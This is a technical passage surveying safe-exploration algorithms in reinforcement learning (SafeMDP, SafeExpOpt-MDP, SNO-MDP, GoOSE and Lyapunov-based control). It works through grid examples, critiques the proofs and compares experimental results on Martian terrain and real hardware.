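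SafeMDP's proof avoids these problems by addressing the reliability of all the intervals before considering certified states, so no step depends on the probability that a state is safe given that the agent chose to certify it. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses the same order for a related algorithm that also maintains optimistic and pessimistic safe sets.

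SafeMDP's proof would also cover SafeExpOpt-MDP, because the two algorithms build the safe region in the same way and the induction does not depend on which permitted states the agent visits or why. However, the proof requires an enormous multiplier.

### Two planning problems

After classifying the states, the agent solves two planning problems. They share a map, actions and rewards, and differ only in a safety indicator I(s′), which is 1 for states the plan may enter and 0 for all others. I(s′) is 1 for safe and uncertain states in the optimistic problem, but only for safe states in the pessimistic one.

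With N steps to go, the exact value of being in state s is

V_N(s, bʳ, bᵍ) = max over a of I(s′) · { E[r(s′)] + γ·V_{N−1}(s′, bʳ′, bᵍ) }.

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, bʳ and bᵍ are the agent's current beliefs about reward and safety, and bʳ′ is its belief about reward after visiting s′. Wachi and colleagues write V̄* for the pessimistic value, V̂* for the optimistic value and V* for the value of the best policy in the original problem, and state that V̄* ≤ V* ≤ V̂* always holds. The upper inequality can fail because the optimistic problem leaves out states like T. If T's exit later proves safe and T holds a large reward, the optimistic value was too low.

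This equation updates the belief about reward along the plan but keeps the belief about safety fixed. The agent can plan for the chance that new ground reveals a better reward, but not for the chance that a measurement turns an uncertain state into a safe one. A purely pessimistic agent would therefore never go out of its way to measure safety. The comparison with the optimistic value gives it a reason to do so.

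The equation is still too hard to solve, because the agent would have to plan for every reward it might observe. Wachi and colleagues use a shortcut called the Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), which Kolter and Ng proposed in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (2009). BEB freezes the belief about reward as well, and makes up for this by adding a bonus of w/(1 + n) to the reward of each state and action. The weight w is fixed, and n counts how often the agent has tried that pair, including any experience built into its prior belief. The bonus is w for something completely new and w/10 after nine tries. The value with the bonus is

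J(s) = max over a of I(s′) · { E[r(s′)] + bonus + γ·J(s′) },

which standard planning methods can solve. The agent computes this twice, for an optimistic Ĵ and a pessimistic J̄. The bonus encourages it to explore reward, and the difference ΔJ = Ĵ − J̄ encourages it to explore safety. In their conference talk, Wachi and colleagues explained that a large difference means the agent needs to explore safety, while a small one means it can concentrate on reward.

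The agent then picks the next state s′ that maximises

J̄ + η·ΔJ, subject to s′ being in Safeₜ.

This equals η·Ĵ + (1 − η)·J̄, so the weight η, between 0 and 1, sets how optimistic the agent is. Optimism affects only which states the agent tries to reach, and even at η = 1 it may enter only safe states.

### A small grid with a rich but uncertain square

The following grid has ten squares, and the agent stands on A.

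```
·  ·  ·  ·  X
G  ·  A  B  R
```

G is safe and gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. R is uncertain and has an expected reward of 1.5 per step. X is unsafe and would give a reward of 5, but neither planning problem includes that reward. All the other squares are safe and give no reward. The discount factor is 0.9, the agent can stay put or move one square, and the example leaves out the bonus.

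Counted from the step when the agent arrives, staying on G forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and staying on R forever is worth 15. Each step of delay multiplies these values by 0.9. From A, the agent can enter G on its second move, which gives a pessimistic value of 9. If it first goes right to B, it can't enter G until its fourth move, and the pessimistic value falls to 7.29. In the optimistic problem, going right lets it enter R on its second move, which gives a value of 13.5.

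| First move | Pessimistic (η = 0) | Mixed (η = 0.5) | Optimistic (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, towards G | **9.00** | 9.97 | 10.94 |
| Stay on A | 8.10 | 10.13 | 12.15 |
| Right, to B | 7.29 | **10.40** | **13.50** |

Moving up is never best. At η = 0, the agent heads for G and ignores R. At η = 0.5 and η = 1, it goes to B, on the border of the uncertain area. The choice switches from G to B at η = 0.4.

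The weight η determines how high the expected reward in an uncertain area must be before the agent goes to investigate. At η = 1, the agent goes to B if R's expected reward is above 1, the reward at G. At η = 0.5, R's expected reward must exceed about 1.19. At η = 0, the agent does not go to B, however high R's expected reward is.

The agent cannot enter R from B yet. At η = 0.5, waiting at B has a mixed value of 10.40 and returning to A has 10.13, so the agent waits and takes readings. With h = −0.5 and L = 1, the agent classifies R as safe once the lower end of the interval at B reaches 0.5. If the true score at B is 1, repeated readings will normally raise the lower end that far, and the agent then enters R and collects 1.5 per step.

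But suppose that the true score at B is 0.3 and that no other safe square scores higher. As long as the intervals are correct, no number of readings can certify R as safe. Unless an upper bound rules R out, it remains uncertain, and ΔJ keeps the agent on B forever. The agent gets no reward there, whereas G would have given it 1 per step.

SafeMDP would avoid this mistake, because B would stop being an expander once its upper end dropped below 0.5, and the agent would then look elsewhere. SafeExpOpt-MDP has no expander test. ΔJ measures how much reward depends on the uncertain states, not how much another reading would reveal about them, although Wachi and colleagues describe it as an information gain criterion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) reports that the SafeExpOpt-MDP agent sometimes got stuck in a local optimum when the safe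 region had not grown enough. A border square like B could be one cause.

### What the consistency theorem proves

The paper's only theorem is about reward. It states that, with probability 1 − δ and for all but the first m steps,

0 ≤ [ η·Ĵ + (1 − η)·J̄ ] − [ η·V̂* + (1 − η)·V̄* ] ≤ ε.

The quantity that the agent maximises is close to the same mixture of the two exact values. The proof applies BEB's guarantee, that J is close to V*, separately to the optimistic and pessimistic problems, then adds the results with weights η and 1 − η.

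The theorem does not limit how much less the agent collects than it could have. In the grid, if the agent knows all the rewards and uses no bonus, J equals V* in both problems. At B, J and V* are both 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 8.1 = 11.55, so the theorem holds with zero error even if the agent is stuck on B and collects nothing. The value 11.55 also doesn't correspond to any sensible policy, since the best the agent could achieve from B is 15 if R is safe and 8.1 if it isn't.

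The theorem doesn't show that the optimistic and pessimistic values eventually converge. If they did, the mixture would be a useful target, because the true value would lie between them. SageDynX, a later algorithm from *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), uses the gap more directly by solving both problems and checking whether the pessimistic reward is close enough to the optimistic one.

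The proof does not fully support even the limited claim. Kolter and Ng's guarantee applies to an agent that follows its own BEB plan. When that plan leads to unfamiliar states, the agent visits them and the bonus shrinks. SafeExpOpt-MDP's agent follows a mixture of two plans and is not allowed to follow the optimistic one into uncertain states. If it never enters R, the count there stays at zero. With a bonus weight of 2.5, as in the experiments, R would be worth 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 per step in the optimistic plan, so Ĵ at B would never fall below 40. The exact value is about 15 if the agent is already fairly sure of R's reward.

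Three further details weaken the link to BEB:

- Kolter and Ng's theorem allows the m bad steps to come at any time, not just at the beginning.
- Their theorem sets the bonus weight to 2H² for a planning horizon of H steps. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about 10 and therefore to a weight of about 200, not 2.5.
- They measure success against the best policy given the agent's beliefs. They also prove that BEB may never find the best policy for the actual environment, because its bonus shrinks too fast.

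Wachi and colleagues call the theorem an asymptotic consistency result and leave convergence rates to future work. In slides for their 2020 paper, Wachi and Sui described the 2018 algorithm as having a probabilistic guarantee of safety but no guarantee of optimality.

### Tests on random maps and Martian terrain

Wachi and colleagues tested the algorithm in three simulated settings, always with η = 0.5, β = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. They compared it with SafeMDP and with Moldovan and Abbeel's method. They also ran one agent that knew the safety scores and another that knew both safety and reward. For a fair comparison, they used BEB to plan in every case.

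The first setting consisted of 100 grids, each 30 by 30 squares, with random rewards and safety scores. Both Gaussian processes used squared-exponential kernels with a lengthscale of two squares, and each run lasted 100 iterations.

The other two scenarios used Martian terrain, with a slope limit of 25 degrees. The reward was 1 per step inside a region of scientific interest and 0 elsewhere. One scenario covered 40 by 30 metres at the site of the SafeMDP experiment, divided into one-metre squares. The other covered 1.75 by 1.75 kilometres around Holden Crater, a former candidate landing site for the Mars 2020 rover, divided into 25-metre squares.

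| Method | Random grids: reward | Explored | First Mars site: reward | Explored | Holden Crater: reward | Explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774 ± 0.183 | 7.4% | 36 | 5.3% | 67 | 11.8% |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.740 ± 0.213 | 8.6% | 29 | 5.8% | 45 | 12.9% |
| SafeMDP | 0.701 ± 0.248 | 10.6% | 5 | 6.7% | 0 | 15.3% |
| Safety known | 0.841 ± 0.089 | – | 48 | – | 78 | – |
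| Safety and reward known | 1.000 | – | 63 | – | 458 | – |

SafeExpOpt-MDP collected the most reward of the three learning methods in every setting, and it explored the least. Its lead over SafeMDP is expected, since SafeMDP does not seek reward. The comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel's method is more informative, and the two are close on the random grids. The paper does not define its ± figures. If they are standard deviations over the 100 grids, and we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the difference of 0.034 is about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A grid-by-grid comparison might show a clearer difference.

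At the Martian sites the margins are larger, 24% and 49%, but the table gives one figure per method with no measure of spread. The Holden Crater result also depended partly on luck. The ground near the start was safe but had no reward, so all directions looked equally good and the rover moved at random until it came across the region of interest.

The low exploration figures are probably not separate evidence of a better balance, because an agent that reaches the region of interest sooner and stays there has less time to visit new squares. At the first Martian site, that region was at least 37 moves from the start. The agent that knew everything scored 63, which fits a run of 100 steps, although the paper does not state the length. If the run was 100 steps, SafeExpOpt-MDP's score of 36 means it spent 64 steps without reward, and the 5.3% of the 1,200 squares it explored is also about 64.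 For Moldovan and Abbeel's method, the corresponding numbers are 71 steps and 70 squares.

Comparing the two agents that had an advantage shows where the reward was lost. On the random grids, not knowing the reward reduced the amount collected by 0.159, from 1 to 0.841. Not knowing which squares were safe reduced it by a further 0.067 for SafeExpOpt-MDP. At Holden Crater the corresponding losses were 380 and 11. Even a rover that knew every hazard collected only 17% of the possible reward there, because it had to find a distant region using a reward model with a lengthscale of two squares. ΔJ helps little in such a place, because it can draw the agent towards an uncertain area only if the reward model indicates that the area is worth visiting.

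None of the experiments isolates the effect of ΔJ. Every run used η = 0.5, so it is unclear how much worse a purely pessimistic agent (η = 0) would have done. On the random grids, some or all of the advantage might come from the reward model or the bonus.

The biggest gap is that the results tables list reward and the share of the map explored, but not the number of safety violations. The paper reports that the rover avoided slopes above 25 degrees in Holden Crater, but not whether any agent entered an unsafe square in the 100 random grids. With β as low as 2, some violations would not be surprising. The researchers also chose the settings of the Gaussian processes by trial and error, which a real rover could not safely do.

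Later papers report these counts. Murali and colleagues list violations next to reward and running time. When Wachi and Sui ran SafeExpOpt-MDP again on Martian terrain, it took no unsafe actions and collected 0.59 of the reward available to an agent with complete knowledge. The best version of their new algorithm, which explores safety first and then decides when to stop, collected 0.81.

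## SNO-MDP and GoOSE: deciding when to stop exploring

SafeMDP maps every safe square it can reach, while SafeExpOpt-MDP's agent can get stuck at the border. Neither has a good rule for how much of the uncertain region is worth classifying as safe or unsafe.

Two later algorithms have a rule for when to stop exploring. SNO-MDP (safe near-optimal MDP), which Wachi and Sui proposed in 2020, first explores to learn which states are safe and stops once the uncertain states can no longer improve the best plan. GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration) takes its goals from a separate planner and investigates only the uncertain states that are relevant to the current goal. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE as an add-on for existing algorithms that ignore safety.

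### Certify first, collect later

In SNO-MDP's first stage, the agent explores as in SafeMDP, with the same stopping rule, but takes readings of reward as well as safety on the way. In the second stage the safe region no longer changes, and the agent looks for the best plan inside it:

J(s) = max over s′ in Safe of { U(s′) + γ·J(s′) }, where U(s′) = μʳ(s′) + √α·σʳ(s′).

Here μʳ and σʳ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward model and √α is its confidence multiplier, so U is the upper end of the reward interval. A square with few readings nearby has a high U, which draws the agent there. If the reward readings there are low, U falls and the agent goes elsewhere.

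Near-optimality is much easier to prove when the stages are separate. Once the region is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an unknown reward, and a standard argument applies. J is at least as large as V*, the best value the agent could achieve, because U is never below the true reward and the region contains every square needed to achieve V*. The agent's actual reward falls short of J only because U overstates the rewards, so if U is too high by at most e at every square, the shortfall is at most e/(1 − γ), or 10e for a discount factor of 0.9.

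Wachi and Sui conclude that, with high probability and for all but t* steps, the agent's policy is worth at least V* − ε_V, where

ε_V = V_max · (Δ + Σ/R_max).

Δ is the permitted chance of a safety failure, R_max is the largest possible reward per step, V_max is R_max/(1 − γ), and Σ bounds the remaining uncertainty about reward. t* limits the length of the first stage. It resembles the product of SafeMDP's limit on readings and the diameter of the map (the number of steps between the two squares farthest apart), because the agent may have to cross the whole map for each reading. V* covers only the region that the agent can safely learn to accuracy ε, so missing a high-reward area behind a square it can never certify as safe does not count against the agent.

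SNO-MDP's proof has two flaws, both probably repairable. First, it wrongly assumes that uncertainty about reward shrinks at every square as the total number of steps grows. A thousand readings at the landing site barely reduce uncertainty about the far side of the map. The optimism in U would eventually send the agent there, but perhaps long after step t*. The corresponding bound in GoOSE's proof correctly divides by the number of readings at the square in question. Second, both papers take the confidence multiplier from the same 2017 theorem, but SNO-MDP uses the square root of the theorem's value, so its intervals use 3 where the theorem requires 9. Removing the root would fix this and make the agent more cautious.

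The two-stage pattern is still in use. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that first finds which performance targets it can safely set for a trained policy, then searches those for the most rewarding one.

### The early-stopping test

The first stage can use up most of a rover's time. Wachi and Sui therefore added a test called ES² (early stopping of exploration of safety), which the agent repeats as it explores:

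1. It treats every state in the optimistic region as open.
2. It assigns each certified state the lower end of its reward interval, and each uncertain state the upper end.
3. It computes the best plan for these rewards.
4. It checks where the plan leads from each certified state. If the next state is always certified too, the agent stops exploring safety and begins the second stage.

The first two steps treat the uncertain region as favourably as the intervals allow, so if the best plan still stays inside the certified region, certifying more states is unlikely to be worth the effort.

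In the small grid from the previous section, G is a safe square worth 1 per step, and R is an uncertain square next to the safe square B. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking from B to G and staying there is worth 8.1. Entering R from B and staying there is worth ten times R's reward per step. The test therefore fails, and the agent keeps exploring, as long as the upper end of R's reward interval is above 0.81. This threshold is below 1 because R is closer to B than G is.

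The SafeExpOpt-MDP agent got stuck because the score at B was too low to certify R. In the same situation, SNO-MDP's early-stopping test may keep failing, but SafeMDP's stopping rule, which SNO-MDP also uses, eventually ends the first stage and lets the agent leave for G.

Wachi and Sui state that early stopping preserves near-optimality, with t* replaced by the step at which the test first passes. The permitted loss is then larger, because Σ shrinks with time and this step comes earlier than t*.

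Another problem with this theorem is that, after the test passes, the agent may use only the certified states that the test's plan leads into. That plan assumed the lowest plausible reward for every certified state. Suppose the safe corner above G has a reward somewhere between −0.5 and 3. The plan avoids the corner and heads for G, so the agent never visits the corner in the second stage, even though its reward might be three times that of G. Allowing the agent to use every certified state in the second stage would solve this.

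### Weighting uncertain states by their chance of being safe

ES² assumes that every uncertain state will turn out to be safe, which keeps the agent exploring for the sake of long shots. A practical variant, P-ES², weights each state by the probability p(s′) that its score meets the threshold, which the Gaussian process supplies:

V(s) = max over s′ of p(s′) · { r′(s′) + γ·V(s′) }.

Here r′ is the reward from step 2 of the test. The formula describes an imaginary world in which each move into s′ succeeds with probability p(s′) and otherwise ends in a dead state that never gives reward. The agent stops exploring when the best plan in this world stays inside the certified region.

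The weighting makes P-ES² give up on uncertain areas much sooner than their odds of being safe justify, because it applies the same risk again at every step. R is either safe or not, so a second step there carries no new risk. Let the upper end of R's reward interval be 1.5, and let p be 1 on the certified squares. If the agent weighted the whole stay on R once, R would be worth 15p, which exceeds 8.1 when p is above 54%, and the agent would keep exploring. Under the formula, staying on R is worth 1.5p/(1 − 0.9p), which exceeds 8.1 only if p is above 92%.

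Wachi and Sui acknowledge that P-ES² is not guaranteed to be near-optimal. It keeps the safety guarantee because both tests only decide when the first stage ends, and the agent never enters an uncertain state in either stage.

### Rewards on Mars and on a synthetic grid

The Mars experiment used the same 40-by-30-metre site and slope limit as before, with a smooth, randomly generated reward. The table gives each method's reward as a share of what an agent with complete knowledge collected.

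| Method | When it stops exploring safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | When probability-weighted plans stay inside | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | When optimistic plans stay inside | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | No separate stage | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | When all expanders are known to accuracy ε | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | Never turns to reward | 0.34 |

None of the methods took an unsafe action.

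The basic two-stage version has the simplest optimality proof of the five but came fourth. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which ignores the first t* steps, whereas the table counts reward from the whole episode. If the agent earned reward at SafeMDP's rate during the first stage and at the full rate afterwards, a total of 0.49 implies that the first stage took roughly 77% of the episode. The same estimate gives 33% for ES² and 29% for P-ES².

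Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from having a stopping test at all. The additional 0.03 from the probability weighting may be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report the number of runs or any measure of spread.

For the synthetic test, Wachi and Sui built GP-Safety-Gym, an open-source environment that shows reward as colour and safety as height. Each world was a randomly generated 20 by 20 grid, and both models used squared-exponential kernels with a lengthscale of two squares. Once SNO-MDP moved to its second stage, it earned as much reward per step as an agent with full knowledge of the environment. P-ES² reached this level sooner than ES². Again, no method took an unsafe action.

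This test was easier than the earlier ones in one important way. The agent could observe the reward and safety of neighbouring squares as well as its own, so it could measure a square before stepping onto it. In the corridor example, a reading at position 0 leaves a standard deviation of 0.48 at position 1. Adding a reading of position 1, taken from position 0, reduces that to 0.10. The kernel then hardly matters for the step, and the main remaining danger is sensor noise. Neighbour readings also help the agent decide when to stop exploring, because it can tell whether the squares just beyond the border are worth reaching.

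### GoOSE: learning only what a goal requires

SNO-MDP's first stage chooses readings without regard to reward. The test can end this stage early, but until then the agent may travel to a distant border where there is nothing valuable to gain. GoOSE instead chooses readings based on the goal.

It works with a separate planner, which Turchetta and colleagues call an oracle. This can be any algorithm that picks the next thing to try from a list of options, such as a route planner or a program for tuning a machine. The two work together as follows:

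1. GoOSE gives the planner the optimistic set, which contains everything that might still prove safe.
2. The planner proposes a goal from this set.
3. If the goal is certified, the agent goes there.
4. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertain states by how relevant they are to the goal. For a rover, those on a short possible route to the goal come first.
5. GoOSE finds the highest-ranked states that a good reading from inside the certified region could certify immediately. Among the places where such a reading is possible, the agent measures at the one with the widest interval.
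6. GoOSE updates both sets. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until the goal is either certified or no longer in the optimistic set, in which case the planner must propose another.

If every uncertain state had the same rank, GoOSE would choose readings the same way SafeMDP does. GoOSE also expands the certified region faster. When one reading is enough to certify a chain of states, each from the one before, GoOSE adds them all at once, while SafeMDP adds one per iteration.

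The loop always ends, because GoOSE demands slightly more of the optimistic set than of the certified one. A state s stays in the optimistic set only if some state z, itself certified or already in the set, satisfies

u(z) − L·d(s, z) − ε ≥ h,

where u(z) is the upper end of the interval at z. Take R and B again, with L = 1, h = −0.5 and ε = 0.1. R stays in the set while the upper end at B is at least 0.6. GoOSE stops measuring at B once the interval there is no wider than 0.1. If the upper end is still at least 0.6 by then, the lower end is at least 0.5, which certifies R. If it isn't, R drops out. No third outcome is possible.

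Suppose the true score at B is 0.3. With noise of 0.1 and a multiplier of 3, two or three readings would normally bring the upper end below 0.6. The planner then has to choose something else, such as G. R may still be safe, but the agent has established that it can't prove this from B to the required accuracy.

### What GoOSE guarantees

GoOSE's main theorem makes much the same assumptions as SafeMDP's, but the designer doesn't have to supply a separate Lipschitz constant. GoOSE measures distance with the kernel, so the bound B on the RKHS norm serves for both. The confidence multiplier is

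B + 4σ√(γₜ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ is the scale of the noise and γₜ is the maximum information gain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state. After a finite number of safety readings, every state in the optimistic set is also certified, which leaves nothing for the planner to propose that the agent cannot safely do.

The planner therefore ends up making the same choices as if it had known the safe region from the start, so any guarantee it has for a known region carries over, except that the agent must also take safety readings. GoOSE has no optimality guarantee of its own, so if the planner chooses poor goals, the agent will still pursue them safely.

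The limit on readings has the same form as SafeMDP's, with a much smaller multiplier. For the ten-position corridor, with the same noise and accuracy as before and a norm bound of 1, the limit falls from over 100 trillion readings to a few hundred thousand. The theorem holds for any ranking of the uncertain states, even a useless one, so evidence that following a goal reduces the number of readings has to come from the experiments.

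### Fewer readings, longer journeys

Turchetta and colleagues first combined GoOSE with the optimisation algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues and compared it with two safe optimisers, SafeOpt and StageOpt. StageOpt is the two-stage method that Wachi and Sui later extended to create SNO-MDP. On 40 one-dimensional and 10 two-dimensional test functions, GoOSE approached the best safe value faster than either optimiser. The gap was wider in two dimensions, where the safe region has a longer border and the other methods take more readings on irrelevant parts of it.

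In the second set of tests, a simulated agent had to find a safe path to a given square. On 800 random grids, with sides of 20 to 90 squares, SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many readings as GoOSE. The Mars version used maps from 16 locations, with four pairs of start and goal squares per map. Each map had sides of 100 to 150 squares and a grid step of 10 metres. The table gives the results as percentages of SafeMDP's.

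| Measure | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed about a fifth fewer readings than SafeExpOpt-MDP and a fourteenth of the computing time per iteration, but its exploration route required 18 times as much travel. Driving a real rover is slow and uses energy, so a shorter route might be worth the extra readings. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that ranking distant states lower would reduce GoOSE's travel, but they don't test this. SafeExpOpt-MDP, however, isn't guaranteed to find a path even if one exists.

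Neither paper compares GoOSE with SNO-MDP, and their results can't be combined because SNO-MDP's measure the reward collected over an episode, while GoOSE's measure the effort of finding a path. SNO-MDP seems the natural choice when reward is spread over the map and the agent must discover it, and GoOSE when a capable planner already exists or the goal is given.

### What a count of zero can show

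The GoOSE paper says that a multiplier of 3 "ensures safety in practice" but doesn't report how many violations occurred. Wachi and Sui report zero violations throughout.

The number of independent trials limits what a count of safety violations can establish. If 100 independent runs produce no violations, the true rate could be as high as 3% per run at the 95% confidence level. The Mars result for SNO-MDP comes from a single site, and repeated runs there would not be independent tests of new terrain.

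The safety models had also been fitted to the environments they were tested on. SNO-MDP's settings for the Martian heights were almost identical to those tuned for SafeMDP, at the same site, until exploration was safe. For GoOSE, Turchetta and colleagues tuned the kernel separately for each map, using 1,000 noisy measurements at random locations. They note that on a real mission these could come from satellite images, which is reasonable for slopes that a satellite can see, but less so for loose sand. The synthetic GoOSE worlds were random draws from a Gaussian process, so the method's central assumption was true by construction. Zero safety violations under these conditions mainly show that the algorithm works when its model is right. They are some evidence that the much smaller multipliers used in practice are adequate in that case, but little evidence of how often the model will be right.

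The SNO-MDP tables don't include an agent that ignores safety, but a later experiment does. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) tested SNO-MDP's two-stage method on grids of 25 by 25 squares. An agent that moved at random took 49 unsafe actions on average, and one that sought reward without regard to safety took 3.4. The two-stage method took none, so it avoided hazards that careless agents ran into.

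But the grids in that experiment had randomly generated features, so there was no particular reason for neighbouring squares to be alike, and a model based on position could learn little. The paper doesn't list the position-based version of SNO-MDP among the methods that came close to the best policy. It may have stayed safe largely by not exploring. An agent that never leaves its safe seed also has no violations, so a violation count is of little use without the reward.

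In the same experiment, the researchers' new algorithm, SPO-LF, learned faster than the two-stage methods. It expands the safe region only when the best next move would leave that region, and it uses sensor data from up to 49 squares ahead. The Gaussian process methods were too slow to run on a grid of 150 by 150 squares.

Tests on real machines are stronger evidence, because experimenters cannot guarantee that the model's assumptions hold. König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, used a modified GoOSE to tune the controller of a rotating drive, a common component of industrial machines. It violated no constraints on the real drive, even when they changed the friction by wrapping elastic bands around the axis. This depended on giving the model a measurement of the current operating conditions. In a simulation without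 that measurement, the algorithm violated both of its constraints several times when they doubled the drive's moment of inertia and then restored it. *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (2024) also reports no violations for a modified GoOSE on real hardware, while a competing method once triggered the emergency stop.

COAT-MPC, a descendant of GoOSE, has a less perfect record. In *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC*, Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues (2025) used it to tune the controller of a model racing car, where a violation meant a lap slower than a set limit. COAT-MPC had no violations in five simulated runs and one violation across three runs with the real car, which they say may have had an outside cause, such as errors in the car's position estimate. SafeOpt averaged 1.8 violations per run in simulation and 5.3 on the real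 car. Part of COAT-MPC's advantage is that it stops sooner, after about 22 laps on the real car, while SafeOpt used all 70. On the real car, SafeOpt had 16 times as many violations per run as COAT-MPC, but about five times as many per lap.

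## Continuous systems: learning how the world moves as well as what is safe

The rover algorithms assume that the agent knows the result of each move, but an agent that controls a drone in wind or a car on a loose surface has to learn this as well. In much of the work on such systems, unlike in the rover problem, the designer knows the limits, such as walls or the edge of a track, but the agent doesn't know how its actions will move it relative to them.

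The agent usually fits one Gaussian process to each coordinate of the next state, as a function of the current state s and the action a. The confidence intervals then leave a set of plausible dynamics,

F = { f : |f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ b·σ(s, a) for every s and a },

where b is the confidence multiplier. A state is safe if some policy keeps the system within its limits under every f in F and ends in a region the agent already knows to be safe. The same policy has to work for every f. If each f had its own escape route, the agent still wouldn't know which one to take, which is the problem Moldovan and Abbeel described with their two possible routes home.

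Long plans are harder to certify than short ones because errors build up. Suppose the model predicts each step to within 1 cm, and two nearby states can end up 1.2 times as far apart after one step. After ten steps, the predicted and real positions can differ by about 26 cm (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2⁹). A good feedback policy makes the future easier to predict by bringing nearby paths closer together. If the distance between them shrinks to 0.9 times its previous value at each step, the difference between the predicted and real positions never exceeds 10 cm.

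### A region the system cannot leave

A Lyapunov function v, a tool from control theory, gives each state a number that is zero at a target and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If a policy lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most c, the system stays in that region and eventually reaches the target. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) shows how to check this condition while the agent is still learning the dynamics.

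With learned dynamics, the agent can predict the next value of v only to within the interval v(μ(s, a)) ± Lᵥ·b·σ(s, a), where Lᵥ is an upper bound on how fast v changes with distance. A state passes if the upper end of this interval is below v(s). The certified region is the largest set {s : v(s) ≤ c} in which every state passes.

For example, if a motor holds a pole upright, v could be the pole's lean in degrees, ignoring its speed. At 20 degrees, the model predicts a lean of 17 after the next step, give or take 2. The worst case is 19, which is less than 20, so the state passes. At 30 degrees, it predicts 27, give or take 4. The worst case is 31, which is more than 30, so the state fails and the certified region must end before it. A state at 40 degrees would not count even if it passed, because the region can't have gaps.

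A computer can only check a grid of states, so the method requires a slightly larger drop in v at each grid point to cover the points in between. No such drop is possible very close to the target, because v can't go below zero, so the method relies there on an initial policy the designer already knows to be safe.

Inside the region, the agent may try any action whose worst-case outcome still lies in the region, even one that makes the pole lean further, because the certified policy can bring the pole back. It picks the allowed state and action with the widest interval. Readings near 20 degrees might narrow the margin at 30 from 4 to 2, which lowers the worst case there to 29 and lets the region grow. The agent also updates its policy, and a better one may recover the pole from angles where the old one failed.

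The states outside the certified region correspond to the uncertain class, and the method has no unsafe class. A state can stay outside the region for reasons that no amount of data would fix, such as a poorly chosen v.

The safety theorem uses the same form of multiplier as GoOSE. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, every certified region lies inside the true one and no exploratory action takes the system out of the true region. The test was a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so its best policy was safe only in a small region. After 50 data points, the agent had trained a neural-network policy with a larger certified region, which lay within the true one, and the pendulum never fell. But as in the SafeMDP experiment, the test used a fixed multiplier,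 here 2, instead of the theorem's, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The grid is the main obstacle to using this method on larger systems. At 100 points per coordinate, a pendulum with an angle and a speed needs 10,000 points, and a drone with six coordinates needs a trillion. The exploration theory also assumes that the agent can reach any state in the region to take a reading.

### Plans that are safe under every model and informative under one

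One way to avoid the grid is to certify a plan instead of a region. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues did this in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. In model predictive control, the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again. Here the agent makes two plans that share a first action. It chooses one for performance. The other is a return plan, which must lead back to a small region where the designer trusts a backup controller and must respect the limits for every plausible outcome. If the agent finds no new return plan at the next step, it can follow the rest of the old one, which is still valid. The uncertain states are those the agent cannot yet include in a return plan.

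This keeps the agent safe but doesn't ensure that it learns enough to do its task well. SageDynX, the algorithm from *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, adds that guarantee. This is hard because an agent with unknown dynamics can't be sure of reaching the place where it wants to take a reading, whereas a rover on a grid can drive there.

The solution is a plan that stays within the limits and ends in the safe region under every f in F, and that passes through a state where the intervals are wide under at least one f. If the real system follows that predicted path, the agent gets an informative reading. If the system strays far from the path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, so the agent still learns something from having passed through a poorly known state.

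For this argument to work, the planner has to aim for more uncertainty than the agent hopes to remove. Let ε_c be the interval width that counts as informative, η the largest possible noise, H the number of steps planned, and L_w the rate at which interval widths can change with distance. If nearby paths neither spread nor converge, the paper's formula for the planner's target width reduces to

ε_d = (1 + L_w)ᴴ·ε_c + ((1 + L_w)ᴴ − 1)·η.

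With L_w = 0.1, the factor (1 + L_w)ᴴ is 2.6 for ten steps and 117 for fifty. The noise is multiplied by nearly the same factor, so for long plans even small disturbances limit how accurately the agent is guaranteed to learn.

Safety here is a property of policies rather than states, so the uncertain region is the set of policies that would be safe with a small margin under some plausible f but not under all of them. As the agent learns, F shrinks and policies move from this set into the certified one. The theorem covers only policies that the agent can reach through gradual changes without passing through an unsafe policy. The agent may not discover a good policy if unsafe ones lie in between, just as a rover may not reach a safe square if the only way there crosses unsafe ground.

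When there is a reward to collect, SageDynX learns the dynamics only where the task requires it and stops when the optimistic and pessimistic rewards nearly match. Between readings, it only has to keep a valid way back to the safe region, not return there, which avoids much of the travel that SafeMDP needs.

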